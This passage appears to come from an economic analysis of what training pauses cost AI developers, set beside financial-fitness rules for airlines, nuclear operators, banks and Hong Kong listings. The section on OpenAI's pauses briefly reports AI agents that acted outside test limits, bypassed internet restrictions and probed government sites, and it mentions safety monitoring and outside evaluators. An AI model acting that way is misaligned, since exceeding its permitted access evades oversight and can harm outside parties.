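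The shutdown probably put more money at risk through the stock market listing than through sales. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, lowered its probability that Anthropic would list before late May 2027 from about 88% to 78%. The public offering and the private share sale alongside it eventually raised about $116.5 billion after fees. (The $81 billion in many news reports leaves out the private sale and the extra shares that the banks bought later.) The ten-point drop therefore reduced the amount Anthropic could expect to raise by that date by about $12 billion. That is nearly 20 times the highest estimate of lost sales, although a later listing would only have delayed the money.

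FutureSearch also cut its pessimistic estimate of what Anthropic would be worth three months after listing from $750 billion to $627 billion, then raised it to about $720 billion when the order ended. Its central estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion throughout. These are one forecaster's judgements, and Anthropic listed about four weeks earlier than FutureSearch had expected. They still suggest that a short interruption can threaten a developer's funding even when the lost sales are trivial.

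Anthropic was also lucky to have closed the $65 billion round about two weeks before the order. A developer that loses its best product halfway through a funding round could be in much more trouble.

### Delaying the next model

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage of training, in which a model learns its basic abilities from a huge collection of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces his explanation. He said the company wanted to better protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve alignment, meaning that the model reliably acts as its developers intend. No security incident had prompted the delay, and he said he would extend it if progress by January was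 too slow.

Anthropic made several other changes at about the same time:

- It paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.
- It will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes this as an experiment.
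- It moved dozens of engineers from capabilities research to safety, security and monitoring, and is moving more than 100 others, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 went on sale on 9 November and are still available, so the delay will reduce sales only after the next model's planned release date. At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic has revenue of about $7.8 billion in six weeks, so a model that raised revenue by 10% to 25% would have added $0.8 billion to $2.0 billion in that time. If revenue has doubled by the planned release date, the lost revenue would double too, but it would still be under 2% of the funds Anthropic had after listing.

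The loss may be smaller than that. Amodei says smaller-scale research continues and will make up part of the lost time, so the model may be less than six weeks late. That research also keeps some of the chips in use, which limits the cost of idle computing capacity.

The cost of the pause on releases is harder to estimate because Anthropic hasn't said which models the pause covers or when it will end. Anthropic loses about $0.6 billion for each month it withholds a model that would have raised revenue by 10%. At that rate, a year-long pause would cost nearly $7 billion, more than any other estimate here.

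If "dozens" means about 50, the company is moving about 150 people to safety work, or 3% of its roughly 5,300 employees. They probably make up a larger share of its researchers, and the main loss is the capabilities research they would have done.

Computing power for safety could become a bigger expense. Anthropic said in September that about 6% of its research computing went to safety in a sample week in July (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). If research took two-thirds of the third-quarter computing bill, safety's 6% share of research computing was about $0.4 billion. Doubling that share would take another $0.4 billion a quarter from other research. One week may not be typical, and the company hasn't published its total spending on safety.

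It is too early to look for any effect on revenue. Anthropic has not published fourth-quarter results, and the delayed model would not have been on sale in that quarter anyway.

### What Anthropic had told investors

Anthropic told investors in its prospectus, published on 26 October, that it had recently delayed pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect the weights from theft. Tech Trenches also quotes Anthropic's warning that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce revenue.

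In an earlier draft that Wang and Soni read, Anthropic said that new models drive its customers' usage, and therefore its revenue, and that a developer has to keep releasing them to stay at the frontier. It called safety work "resource-intensive" and said its returns were unclear. According to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, Anthropic also warned that it might discover a model's dangerous abilities only after releasing it, and then have to withdraw, retrain or modify it "at significant expense".

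Anthropic also warned that failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand, business and finances, NDTV Profit reports. A delay that prevents a serious accident could therefore save money, but nobody can observe the prevented accident.

Warnings like these are weak evidence about the size of the costs. Companies list almost every risk they can think of in a prospectus because shareholders can sue over one they left out, and Anthropic gave no amounts or probabilities for these risks. The disclosure about pretraining is stronger evidence because it concerned something the company had already done.

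### The share price on 30 November

Anthropic's shares rose by $14.57, or 15.9%, to $106.45 on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to WPXI. Counting all shares, that added roughly $260 billion to the company's value. Several other things could have moved the price, so the rise isn't clear evidence that investors welcomed the delay, or even that they didn't mind it.

The most important was forced buying by a large group of funds. MSCI, which compiles stock market indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, so funds that copy those indexes had to buy the shares whatever they thought of Amodei's essay. The price was up only about 7% in the morning, so more than half of the rise came later, nearer the time when these funds had to buy. Traders who knew about the addition could also have bought in advance. The shares had already risen 12% between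 24 November and the last close before the announcement.

The delay wasn't entirely news, either, because Anthropic had already disclosed in its prospectus that it had postponed pretraining by more than a month. Amodei added the dates and the possibility of an extension. OpenAI also called for limits on superintelligence that day, which may have reassured investors that Anthropic's main rival would slow down too. Some investors may have liked Amodei's proposals for regulation, since a rich company can afford compliance costs that would burden a smaller competitor.

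Economists usually isolate the effect of an announcement on a share price by subtracting the movement of the wider market and of similar companies. That method works badly here because the share had only seven trading days of history and an index purchase happened at the same time. The price rise can show only that everything else that day outweighed any dislike investors had for the delay.

Anthropic received no money from the rise in its share price, but if the price held, it could raise about 16% more by selling the same number of new shares.

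### Lead time as the main price

Amodei has emphasized the lost lead more than the lost sales, and called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. The delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead over Anthropic's nearest American rival, and 12% to 23% of a lead of six to twelve months over Chinese developers.

The same delay also means more lost progress when development is faster. The evaluation group METR found that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Six weeks in late 2026 therefore brings about as much progress on such tasks as 12 weeks did a year earlier, with a range of 8 to 18 weeks.

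How much of its lead a developer loses also depends on the kind of delay. While Anthropic held back Mythos, its own researchers could in principle still use the model, so the company's research lead may have shrunk less than its market lead. Postponing pretraining delays the next model for both researchers and customers, so a week of it should reduce the lead more than a week of holding back a finished model, even though it loses fewer immediate sales.

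Losing its lead could eventually reduce Anthropic's revenue. That revenue is about $17 billion a quarter, so every ten percentage points of quarterly growth are worth $1.7 billion in the next quarter. If a rival overtook Anthropic and Anthropic's growth slowed by that much for one quarter, its revenue would stay lower until it caught up. The loss could total about $7 billion in a year, several times the direct cost of selling a model six weeks late. So Amodei is probably right that losing the lead would cost more than the delayed sales, unless rivals also slow down, in which case Anthropic would lose much less.

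In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or 5% to 7% of its length.

Anthropic could lose six weeks to its competitors and the first dangerous model could still arrive almost on schedule, either because a competitor builds it or because Anthropic's smaller experiments keep research moving. The low estimate is a strong argument against relying on one company to slow the whole field, but a weaker one against the delay itself, which Amodei justified mainly by the security and alignment work Anthropic would do in the meantime. If that work prevents the theft of a dangerous model, an estimate that counts only days leaves out most of the benefit.

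### Whether outsiders can verify the delay

All these estimates assume that Anthropic would otherwise have started pretraining in November. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see when pretraining begins. Anthropic also decides for itself when its security and alignment are good enough. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that it might have finished pretraining one group of models and moved on to the later stages of training them, as it would have done anyway, in which case the delay cost nothing.

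There are some reasons to believe Anthropic. The legal risk of making a false statement in a prospectus persuaded even Tech Trenches that the company had postponed something. Other commenters argued that an employee would probably expose a fake pause, and that Anthropic would be risking its reputation for a small gain. These arguments support the existence of a delay more than its exact length, because a company could describe its most optimistic schedule as the original plan and no one could prove that this was misleading.

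The events that Anthropic didn't choose are much easier to date. Court records and government orders show when the military dispute started and when the export restrictions began and ended. For Mythos, the public can confirm the April announcement and the June release, but only Anthropic knows whether the model was ready to sell in February. If the model needed two more months of ordinary testing, the estimated cost of the hold falls by about 30%, because revenue was lower in February and March than later in the spring.

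After Anthropic made earlier, temporary changes of pace, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) in September that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of one-off decisions to slow down. To verify a training delay, an outside evaluator would need to see the schedule before the company changed it, then check the computing records for when the run began. Anthropic has promised to give evaluators the same kind of access as employees, but Mowshowitz says that AI companies have not fully delivered on that promise, partly because they want to protect their trade secrets.

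## OpenAI's training pauses in 2026

OpenAI twice stopped training its most capable models in 2026, for two weeks in the summer and for up to 11 days in September. Both pauses followed incidents in which its AI agents acted outside the limits of their tests. OpenAI paused even though it was burning far more cash than Anthropic, but this is weak evidence that financial slack is unimportant, because the pauses were short and fairly cheap. Even if all its training had stopped and every chip had stood idle, the wasted capacity would have been worth no more than about 7% of the $45 billion in cash that OpenAI expects to burn in 2026.

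### What OpenAI stopped and when

The summer pause began around 20 July, when OpenAI shut down a service that its training runs used, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). It restored the service with tighter restrictions. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error) on the latest models it planned to release. Work on customer products and some other research continued. OpenAI had never before paused development for safety reasons, according to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

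On 7 August OpenAI added restrictions on one forthcoming model, Astra. Its tests could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical" cybersecurity risk, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

| Period | What OpenAI stopped | Condition for resuming |
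|---|---|---|
| Two weeks from about 20 July | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Stronger research systems, tested against attack, and wider monitoring |
| Until 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Evidence from smaller runs that the safeguards worked and the models behaved as intended |
| From 7 August | Astra work that fell short of the new security rules | Each project had to meet the rules |
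| 20 September to 1 October | Training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | Proof that the fault was gone, and further attack tests |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the conditions for the summer, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the restart date of the largest run. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold at the start of September.

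Most of the work affected by OpenAI's September pause may have stopped for only about six days, rather than the 11 usually reported. OpenAI said it resumed 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, which puts the start on 20 September. But OpenAI at first stopped only one training run, which it later abandoned (*OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026)). The wider halt came around 25 September, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

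OpenAI decided for itself when it had met its conditions for resuming training. It resumed on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The day before the announcement, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research described weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year and said they had not verified the company's fixes.

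### What a paused cluster costs

The cost of pausing a cluster, a large group of linked chips, is

Cost of pause = days × daily cost of chips, power and staff × (1 − share reused)

The developer pays rent for the chips or, if it owns them, bears their depreciation (the purchase price spread over the years of use). The share reused is the part of the capacity's value that the developer recovers by using the chips for customers, safety work or smaller experiments.

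Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks list prices at 75 providers. In November 2026 the median was $5.45 an hour for the newest group of chips and $1.60 for chips from 2020 to 2023. Rental prices usually include electricity, so adding it separately would count it twice. OpenAI has not said how many chips it stopped, so the next table assumes a cluster of 100,000. It also assumes 500 staff who each cost $1 million a year.

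| Two-week pause | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Price per chip per hour | $1.60 | $5.45 |
| Chips and power | $54m | $183m |
| Staff | $19m | $19m |
| Total before reuse | $73m | $202m |
| Share reused | 85% | 25% |
| Net cost | $11m | $152m |

The prices are uncertain. The research firm SemiAnalysis put the price of the older H100 chip at $2.82 an hour in March 2026, well above the low case. The rental price of Nvidia's newer B200 chip rose from $2.31 to $4.95 in six weeks that spring, according to Tunguz (2026). OpenAI probably pays less than list prices because it orders huge amounts of computing capacity years ahead.

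A developer that owns its data centres would use depreciation instead. Hargreaves Lansdown's analysts assume a cost of $30 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt for SpaceX. Depreciated over five years, that is $16 million to $27 million a day per gigawatt, excluding power and staff.

The staff figure is a guess, but computing probably costs more than staff. OpenAI spent $19.2 billion on research and development in 2025 and paid $10.6 billion of it to Microsoft, according to TechSpot. Most of that payment was presumably for computing.

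### Why reuse matters more than length

The 85% in the low case comes from OpenAI's records. In the week after it restricted Astra on 7 August, the chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Those assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips in the comparison, and that total use fell by about 2%.

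OpenAI reused less of its idled computing in July. It reports that computing for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows, but gives no number. A developer that restricts one model can still train others, but shutting down a shared service stops all the work that depends on it. The 25% in the high case is a guess at how much computing a developer could reuse during such a shutdown.

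Even the 85% figure overstates what OpenAI recovered, because it measures the share of chips reused, not the value of the work they ran. Researchers had presumably given those chips to Astra because they thought that was the best use of them. If the replacement work was worth half as much, OpenAI recovered about 43% of the value.

The next table applies the high price to three lengths of pause. The longest, 39 days, is the time between the July shutdown and the restart of OpenAI's largest run.

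| Length of pause | Nothing reused | 25% reused | 50% reused | 85% reused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 days | $159m | $119m | $79m | $24m |
| 14 days | $202m | $152m | $101m | $30m |
| 39 days | $564m | $423m | $282m | $85m |

A 39-day pause with 85% of the capacity reused costs less than an 11-day pause with 25% reused. In the formula, doubling the share of capacity left idle has the same effect as doubling the number of days. But the idle share varies more, from 15% to 75% in these cases, while OpenAI's two pauses differed by only three days. A developer can also prepare to reuse more capacity by keeping safety experiments ready to run. OpenAI gave safety and alignment projects priority when it moved work to its more secure systems.

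A pause can also be less effective if the developer moves computing capacity from the restricted model to other capable models. This saves money, but the developer's overall progress may barely slow. Experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August, partly because the company had more chips than a year earlier.

A developer's ability to lease idle chips to other companies during a pause depends on the market. Chips were so scarce in the spring that SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compared renting a cluster to buying drugs. By early December, when The Information published *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026), it was also reporting unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates.

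### The cost compared with OpenAI's cash burn

Early in the year, OpenAI planned to spend $32 billion on training models in 2026, according to The Decoder, or $88 million a day. If both pauses had stopped all of that training for their full 25 days and OpenAI had reused nothing, the pauses would have wasted $2.2 billion, or 5% of its expected cash burn for the year. With 85% reused, the waste falls to $0.3 billion, or 0.7%.

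OpenAI's total spending in 2026 is about 45% higher than it forecast when it made that plan. If its training budget grew by the same percentage, the cost with no reuse rises to $3.2 billion, or 7% of cash burn. The true cost was lower, because OpenAI stopped only part of its training.

Most of this waste did not add to cash burn, since OpenAI would have paid for the same chips and staff if training had continued. The pauses used up slack mainly by delaying sales and adding the cost of new safeguards. OpenAI said the security work came at "great cost" but gave no amount. Experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the July incident probably cost $4 million to $15 million.

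The safeguards could cost more than the pauses. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI will not pass this cost on to customers and has not said how much of its computing it monitors. If a quarter of the $32 billion training budget pays for monitored work, monitoring would cost $1.6 billion a year, about five times the cost of the two pauses assuming 85% reuse.

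### Astra's release and the sales that followed

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold and judged its safeguards good enough for release. It began releasing the model within days (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*), but at first let only a small group of testers use the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how late Astra's release was. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted in August that the planned date was unclear. About six weeks passed between the July shutdown and the release, so the delay was probably shorter. OpenAI's revenue averaged about $0.8 billion a week in the third quarter. If Astra raised revenue by 10% to 25%, the range used for Anthropic's models, a full six-week delay would have cost $0.5 billion to $1.2 billion in sales. That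 is more than the idle chips would have cost with 85% reuse.

Customers stayed interested in the meantime. OpenAI's sales jumped after the launch, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed by Freedom Bunker's partisan account, *From Bad To Worse* (2026). On OpenRouter, OpenAI's share of business spending, compared with Anthropic's, rose from about 20% in January to nearly 60% in the weeks after the launch.

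The gain did not last. OpenAI's share has since fallen to the mid-30s. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal outlook for the quarter. The Journal's sources blamed this on the cool reception of the next model, GPT-6.2. GPT-6.2 might have received less training because of the September pause, but that is speculation.

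### Whether the pauses count against the importance of slack

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training in 2026. If financial slack decided which developers pause, OpenAI would have been less likely to do so than Anthropic, because its operating loss in the third quarter was roughly 20 times Anthropic's and it held less cash. Anthropic said in August that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that had led OpenAI to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026).

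But OpenAI had enough money for these pauses. It had more than $100 billion at the end of September, and even the lowest estimate of how long it could afford a delay starting in January 2027 is 11 months. A real test of financial slack would require a pause of many months or a developer close to running out of cash.

Money may still have influenced how long the pauses lasted. Friar (2026), in *The Work Now Within Reach*, wrote that OpenAI judges each investment partly by how quickly it becomes productive, and an idle cluster rates poorly on that measure. Nolan describes both companies as competing to look attentive to safety before their listings, without slowing so much that they lost customers to a rival. A short, public pause suits both aims. Outsiders don't know how long OpenAI's safety staff wanted to wait, so they can't tell whether the company ended the pauses early to save money.

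OpenAI also had limited choice. Its framework committed it to pausing development of a model that reached the Critical level, which explains the August restrictions on Astra. The two-week pause began before OpenAI had those test results, so the commitment doesn't explain it, but OpenAI could hardly have kept training on systems it knew to be insecure. Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI needs to hit pause*, was among those who thought it had to stop. In September, lawmakers were also pressuring OpenAI, and its argument that the training was safe had just turned out to rest on a false assumption.

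OpenAI wrote the framework and can relax it. The April 2025 version lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

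OpenAI did not invoke this clause in its August and September statements about Astra. Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, instead hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers shared safety standards, and that he wanted frameworks like OpenAI's to become mandatory, with outside enforcement.

The clause could matter more in a longer pause. If a careless rival released a model during one, OpenAI would lose customers just as the clause allowed it to relax its rules. OpenAI could afford to keep its rules if it had years of delay capacity, but doing so would be much harder if its next funding round depended on matching the rival's model.

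## Rules that test an operator's finances: airlines, nuclear power, banks and Hong Kong listings

No US regulator requires a frontier AI developer to show that it could pay its bills during a delay. American airlines, nuclear plant operators and banks face financial tests, and the Hong Kong stock exchange applies one to some technology companies before they list. Some companies in all three American industries have passed their tests and later run out of money or needed rescuing, usually because the test assumed a milder scenario than the one that occurred or because nobody repeated it in time. Two Chinese AI developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed under the Hong Kong rules in January 2026 and published estimates of their cash burn. Zhipu's cash burn estimate was roughly right, but its estimate of how long its cash would last was out of date within months because it could suddenly raise far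 more money.

### Airlines: three months without revenue

A new American airline needs a safety certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and a finding from the Transportation Department that it is fit to operate. The US Department of Transportation examines whether the managers are competent, whether the company has a realistic plan and enough money, and whether it is likely to obey the law. The financial part has a simple formula:

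Funds needed = costs before the first flight + three months of normal operating costs

The applicant can't count ticket sales. If it expects to spend $10 million on preparations and $8 million a month once it is flying, it needs $34 million to cover the preparations and three months of flights, even if it has already sold every seat. It also needs independent evidence that it has the money, such as a letter from its bank.

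An airline can't start flying until it satisfies the department. In 2016 Aerodynamics Inc. postponed a new service from Youngstown, Ohio, because regulators needed more time to check its test flights and finances. The airline had supported its case with an agreement that guaranteed $1.2 million of revenue in the first year, according to Business Journal Daily's *Regulators Not Sure ADI Meets Financial Fitness Test*.

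The department continues to monitor airlines' finances after they start flying. US regulations (eCFR) also require a new review of an airline's fitness after some events, such as a shareholder gaining control of 10% of the votes or a change of chief executive. An airline that stops flying must submit its information again at least 45 days before it resumes.

The FAA considers an airline's financial condition as a risk factor when planning safety inspections. When an airline lays off staff, shrinks its fleet or falls behind on payments to suppliers, inspectors can visit more often and look for postponed maintenance. They have reason to do so because studies have linked low profits to accidents.

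Nobody can count the accidents that the fitness test has prevented, because the airlines it kept out never flew. Passing the test clearly doesn't keep an airline in business for long. Skybus raised about $160 million before its first flight in May 2007, far more than most new airlines, and closed in April 2008 as fuel prices rose. Having money doesn't guarantee safety either. ValuJet had passed the test and was very profitable when one of its planes crashed in Florida in May 1996, killing all 110 people on board.

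### Nuclear plants: a five-year forecast

Since 1968 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and its predecessor have asked applicants for detailed financial information. Under the rule known as 10 CFR 50.33, a company that wants to run a reactor must show that it has the money to cover its operating costs for the period of the licence, or "reasonable assurance" of obtaining it. It estimates its costs for each of the first five years and names the sources of funds. In effect, it must show that

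Expected revenue + other funds ≥ expected operating costs, in each of five years

This test is much milder than the one for airlines, because the company can count expected income from electricity it has not yet sold. A plant with a good enough forecast could pass with almost no cash. The NRC's reviewers partly make up for this by asking some applicants whether they could pay their fixed costs during a six-month shutdown. If the answers don't satisfy the NRC, it can refuse the licence or attach conditions, such as a promise of support from the parent company.

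Electric utilities have been exempt since 1984. The NRC reasoned that state regulators set their prices high enough to cover their costs, so they would always have money to run their plants safely. But a utility with regulated prices can run out of money. Public Service Company of New Hampshire went bankrupt in 1988, largely because of what it had spent on building the Seabrook reactor, and the NRC still licensed Seabrook for full power in 1990. The exemption concerns the cost of running a plant rather than building one, so the bankruptcy didn't strictly disprove the NRC's reasoning.

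The NRC checks finances when it first licenses a plant and when a licence is transferred. It can make extra checks when it sees a reason to, but it doesn't routinely repeat the review when a licence is renewed. A utility that is about to lose its regulated prices must submit a five-year forecast at least 75 days beforehand, under the Code of Federal Regulations (*10 C.F.R. § 50.76*, 2004).

The NRC has adopted a looser standard in Part 53, its newer set of licensing rules. Under *10 C.F.R. § 53.1413*, an applicant must show only that it "appears to be financially qualified". If it has no more than half the money for construction when it applies, it should propose licence conditions that let the NRC confirm the funding before building starts. This is a sensible response to a common problem. Investors may refuse to commit billions of dollars until a project has its licence, but the regulator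 wants to see the money before granting one.

### Money set aside to close a reactor

Owners must also save for decommissioning, the work of dismantling a reactor and removing its radioactive material. The NRC treats this separately from the cost of running the plant. For a pressurised water reactor, the most common American type, with a heat output of P megawatts between 1,200 and 3,400, the minimum is

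Minimum fund = ($75 million + $0.0088 million × P) × price adjustment

The first part gives $101.4 million in 1986 prices for a 3,000-megawatt reactor. The adjustment then weights the change in costs since 1986 at 65% for labour, 13% for energy and 22% for burying the waste.

Most reactor owners pay into a trust outside their control, and some use guarantees or insurance. They report the balance every two years, or every year as closure approaches, and must make up any shortfall. After stock markets fell in 2008, the NRC used these reports to identify apparent shortfalls at 26 reactors.

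The trusts also protect the money from an owner's other financial troubles. FirstEnergy Solutions, which owned three nuclear plants, could no longer pay its debts and filed for bankruptcy in 2018. The funds for closing its reactors were separate, and the plants kept running while it reorganised. Critics reasonably object that if a fund proves too small, the public could end up paying the difference even if the parent company is rich, because many plants belong to a limited liability company whose only asset is that plant.

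### Banks: thirty days of withdrawals

The Basel Committee designed the liquidity coverage ratio after the 2008 financial crisis. It measures whether a bank could survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals:

Liquidity coverage ratio = high-quality liquid assets ÷ net cash outflows over 30 days

The liquid assets are mainly cash, deposits at the central bank and government bonds. Regulators fix the share of each kind of deposit that the bank must assume customers will withdraw. The bank can offset up to 75% of its outflows with money it expects to receive, so it always needs some liquid assets. The ratio must normally be at least 100%.

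Here is the calculation for an invented bank with $200 billion of deposits, using typical American withdrawal rates.

| Item | Amount | Assumed rate | Cash flow over 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insured household deposits | $100bn | 3% | $3bn out |
| Other household deposits | $20bn | 10% | $2bn out |
| Uninsured deposits from ordinary companies | $80bn | 40% | $32bn out |
| Loan repayments due | $5bn | 100% | $5bn in |
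| Net outflow | | | $32bn |

If the bank has $40 billion of liquid assets, its ratio is 125% and it passes comfortably. But if customers withdrew a quarter of its deposits in one day, it would need $50 billion that day and be $10 billion short.

Withdrawals of that size are possible. On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank, whose customers were mostly technology companies and their investors, announced that it had lost $1.8 billion on a sale of bonds and wanted to raise new capital. More than 90% of its deposits were above the limit for government insurance, so customers had a strong reason to withdraw before others did. The next day they withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of the bank's deposits. On 10 March they asked for another $100 billion, and regulators closed the bank.

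The liquidity coverage ratio did not apply to Silicon Valley Bank because regulators had exempted banks of its type in 2019. The Federal Reserve's review of the failure estimated that, under the earlier rules, the bank would have been about 9% short of the required liquid assets in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023. So the test would probably have given a warning, but even a bank that met it exactly could not have paid out $142 billion in two days.

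The bank began failing its internal stress tests in July 2022. According to the same review, its managers responded partly by switching to less conservative assumptions. A company that chooses its own test scenario can improve its result without obtaining more money.

Credit Suisse is a better example of the ratio's limits because it was subject to the rule and met it. It reported a ratio of about 150% in mid-March 2023, days before the Swiss authorities arranged its sale to UBS.

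Large American banks calculate the ratio every business day and publish a quarterly average. A bank that falls below 100% must tell its regulator, and if it stays there for three business days it must submit a plan to recover. The rule has probably made banks hold more liquid assets, but the bank runs of 2023 showed that 30 days can be far too long a period to average over.

### Hong Kong: fifteen months of costs

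In March 2023 the Hong Kong exchange opened a listing route, Chapter 18C, for "specialist technology companies" that can't meet its usual financial requirements. A *commercial* company had revenue of at least HK$250 million in its latest audited year. A *pre-commercial* company had less. It must have enough money, including what it will raise by listing, to cover at least 125% of its costs for the next 12 months, according to JD Supra's *Hong Kong's New Listing Regime for Specialist Technology Companies*:

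(Available working capital + listing proceeds) ÷ next 12 months' costs ≥ 1.25

At a steady rate of spending, that is 15 months of costs. For commercial companies, Chapter 18C adds nothing to the exchange's ordinary rules, which already require a year's working capital. Legal guides differ mostly in how they present this. MinterEllison's *The Hong Kong Stock Exchange welcomes Specialist Technology Companies* (2023) lists no requirement for commercial companies, while JD Supra's *Hong Kong Stock Exchange Welcomes Specialist Tech Companies Under New Chapter 18C* gives a figure of 100%.

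The company's directors and the bank sponsoring the listing prepare the figures, and the exchange reviews them. A company that fails the test can't list by this route unless the exchange makes an exception, which its rules allow in individual cases (HKEX, 2023). The rule is too new to judge whether it keeps weak companies out.

### What Zhipu and MiniMax told investors

Both developers used Chapter 18C, but only Zhipu had enough revenue to list as a commercial company. Its 2024 revenue was RMB312 million, while MiniMax's was $30.5 million (about HK$238 million), just below the threshold. MiniMax therefore had to pass the 125% test, while Zhipu did not have to, even though it was burning more cash.

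| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Type of company under Chapter 18C | Commercial | Pre-commercial |
| Funds counted | RMB8.94bn (about $1.3bn), October 2025 | $1.05bn, September 2025 |
| Assumed monthly cash burn | RMB327m (about $46m) | $27.9m |
| Runway without the listing | 27 months | 37 months |
| Runway with all the listing proceeds | 39 months | Almost 60 months, before fees |

In *China's AI firms tread treacherous path to profit*, Mak gives similar figures for Zhipu, with a runway of just over two years before the listing and a little over three after it. The MiniMax runways are its funds divided by its expected burn. Maples Group, which advised MiniMax, puts the gross proceeds of MiniMax's listing at about HK$4.8 billion ($615 million).

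MiniMax passed the 125% test easily. Its costs in the first nine months of 2025 ran at about $377 million a year, so it needed roughly $471 million. It had more than twice that before selling any new shares.

The two companies calculated cash burn differently. MiniMax added up the net cash used in its operations, capital spending and lease payments. Zhipu also included the net amount it put into investment products, which made its burn look higher even though it still owned the investments. Its operations alone used about RMB221 million a month in the first half of 2025.

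Zhipu's funds were less secure than MiniMax's because they included bank credit that lenders had committed but Zhipu had not used. At the end of 2025 it had RMB2.25 billion of cash and bank balances, according to the data service etnet, and RMB0.9 billion of other current assets, some of which may have been investments. Even allowing for two months of cash burn since October, more than half of the RMB8.94 billion must have been bank credit. Zhipu's cash alone would have lasted seven months at the assumed burn rate. The rest of its runway depended on meeting the banks' loan conditions.

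MiniMax's estimate had a different weakness. The company estimated that its funds would last 37 months, based on the average of $27.9 million a month it expected to burn in 2025, or $335 million for the year. It had burned only $211 million by the end of September, which left $124 million for the last three months, or $41 million a month. At that rate its funds would have lasted 25 months.

MiniMax also shows why the current ratio, the usual measure of available slack, can mislead. Its ratio in September 2025 was 0.43, which would normally suggest a company about to miss its payments. But almost all of its short-term liabilities were preferred shares that would turn into ordinary shares when it listed. Excluding these shares, the ratio was about 9.

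### How the estimates held up

Zhipu's burn estimate looks accurate so far. The company received about RMB3.79 billion from its January listing after fees, but its cash and bank balances rose by only RMB1.74 billion in the first half of 2026. The difference implies that it burned about RMB341 million a month, 4% above the estimate. This check is rough because Zhipu burned more than that if it took on new borrowing, and less if it moved money into investments. Stock Analysis' *Knowledge Atlas Technology Joint Stock Company Limited (HKG:2513)*, which uses Zhipu's formal name, reports a lower figure for 2025 on a narrower measure, with negative free cash flow of RMB2.26 billion, or RMB188 million a month.

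The assumptions behind the estimate were less accurate. Zhipu had assumed it would not make large investments or buy much equipment, but its property and equipment grew by 30% in six months. Research spending was 37% higher than a year earlier. Revenue also grew fivefold, to RMB954 million, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* (2026). These errors seem to have roughly cancelled out.

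The narrower loss in that headline is a poor guide to Zhipu's cash, for much the same reason as Anthropic's headline loss. Huxiu's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026) points out that the loss widened from RMB1.75 billion to RMB1.96 billion if share-based pay and changes in the value of financial instruments are excluded. Growth has since accelerated, and Huxiu estimates that Zhipu's revenue in August alone was about RMB900 million, nearly as much as in the first half. After paying the direct costs of serving customers, Zhipu kept about 25% of its revenue from selling access to its models. At that margin, August's sales would cover roughly 60% of a month's research spending, compared with 12% in the first half.

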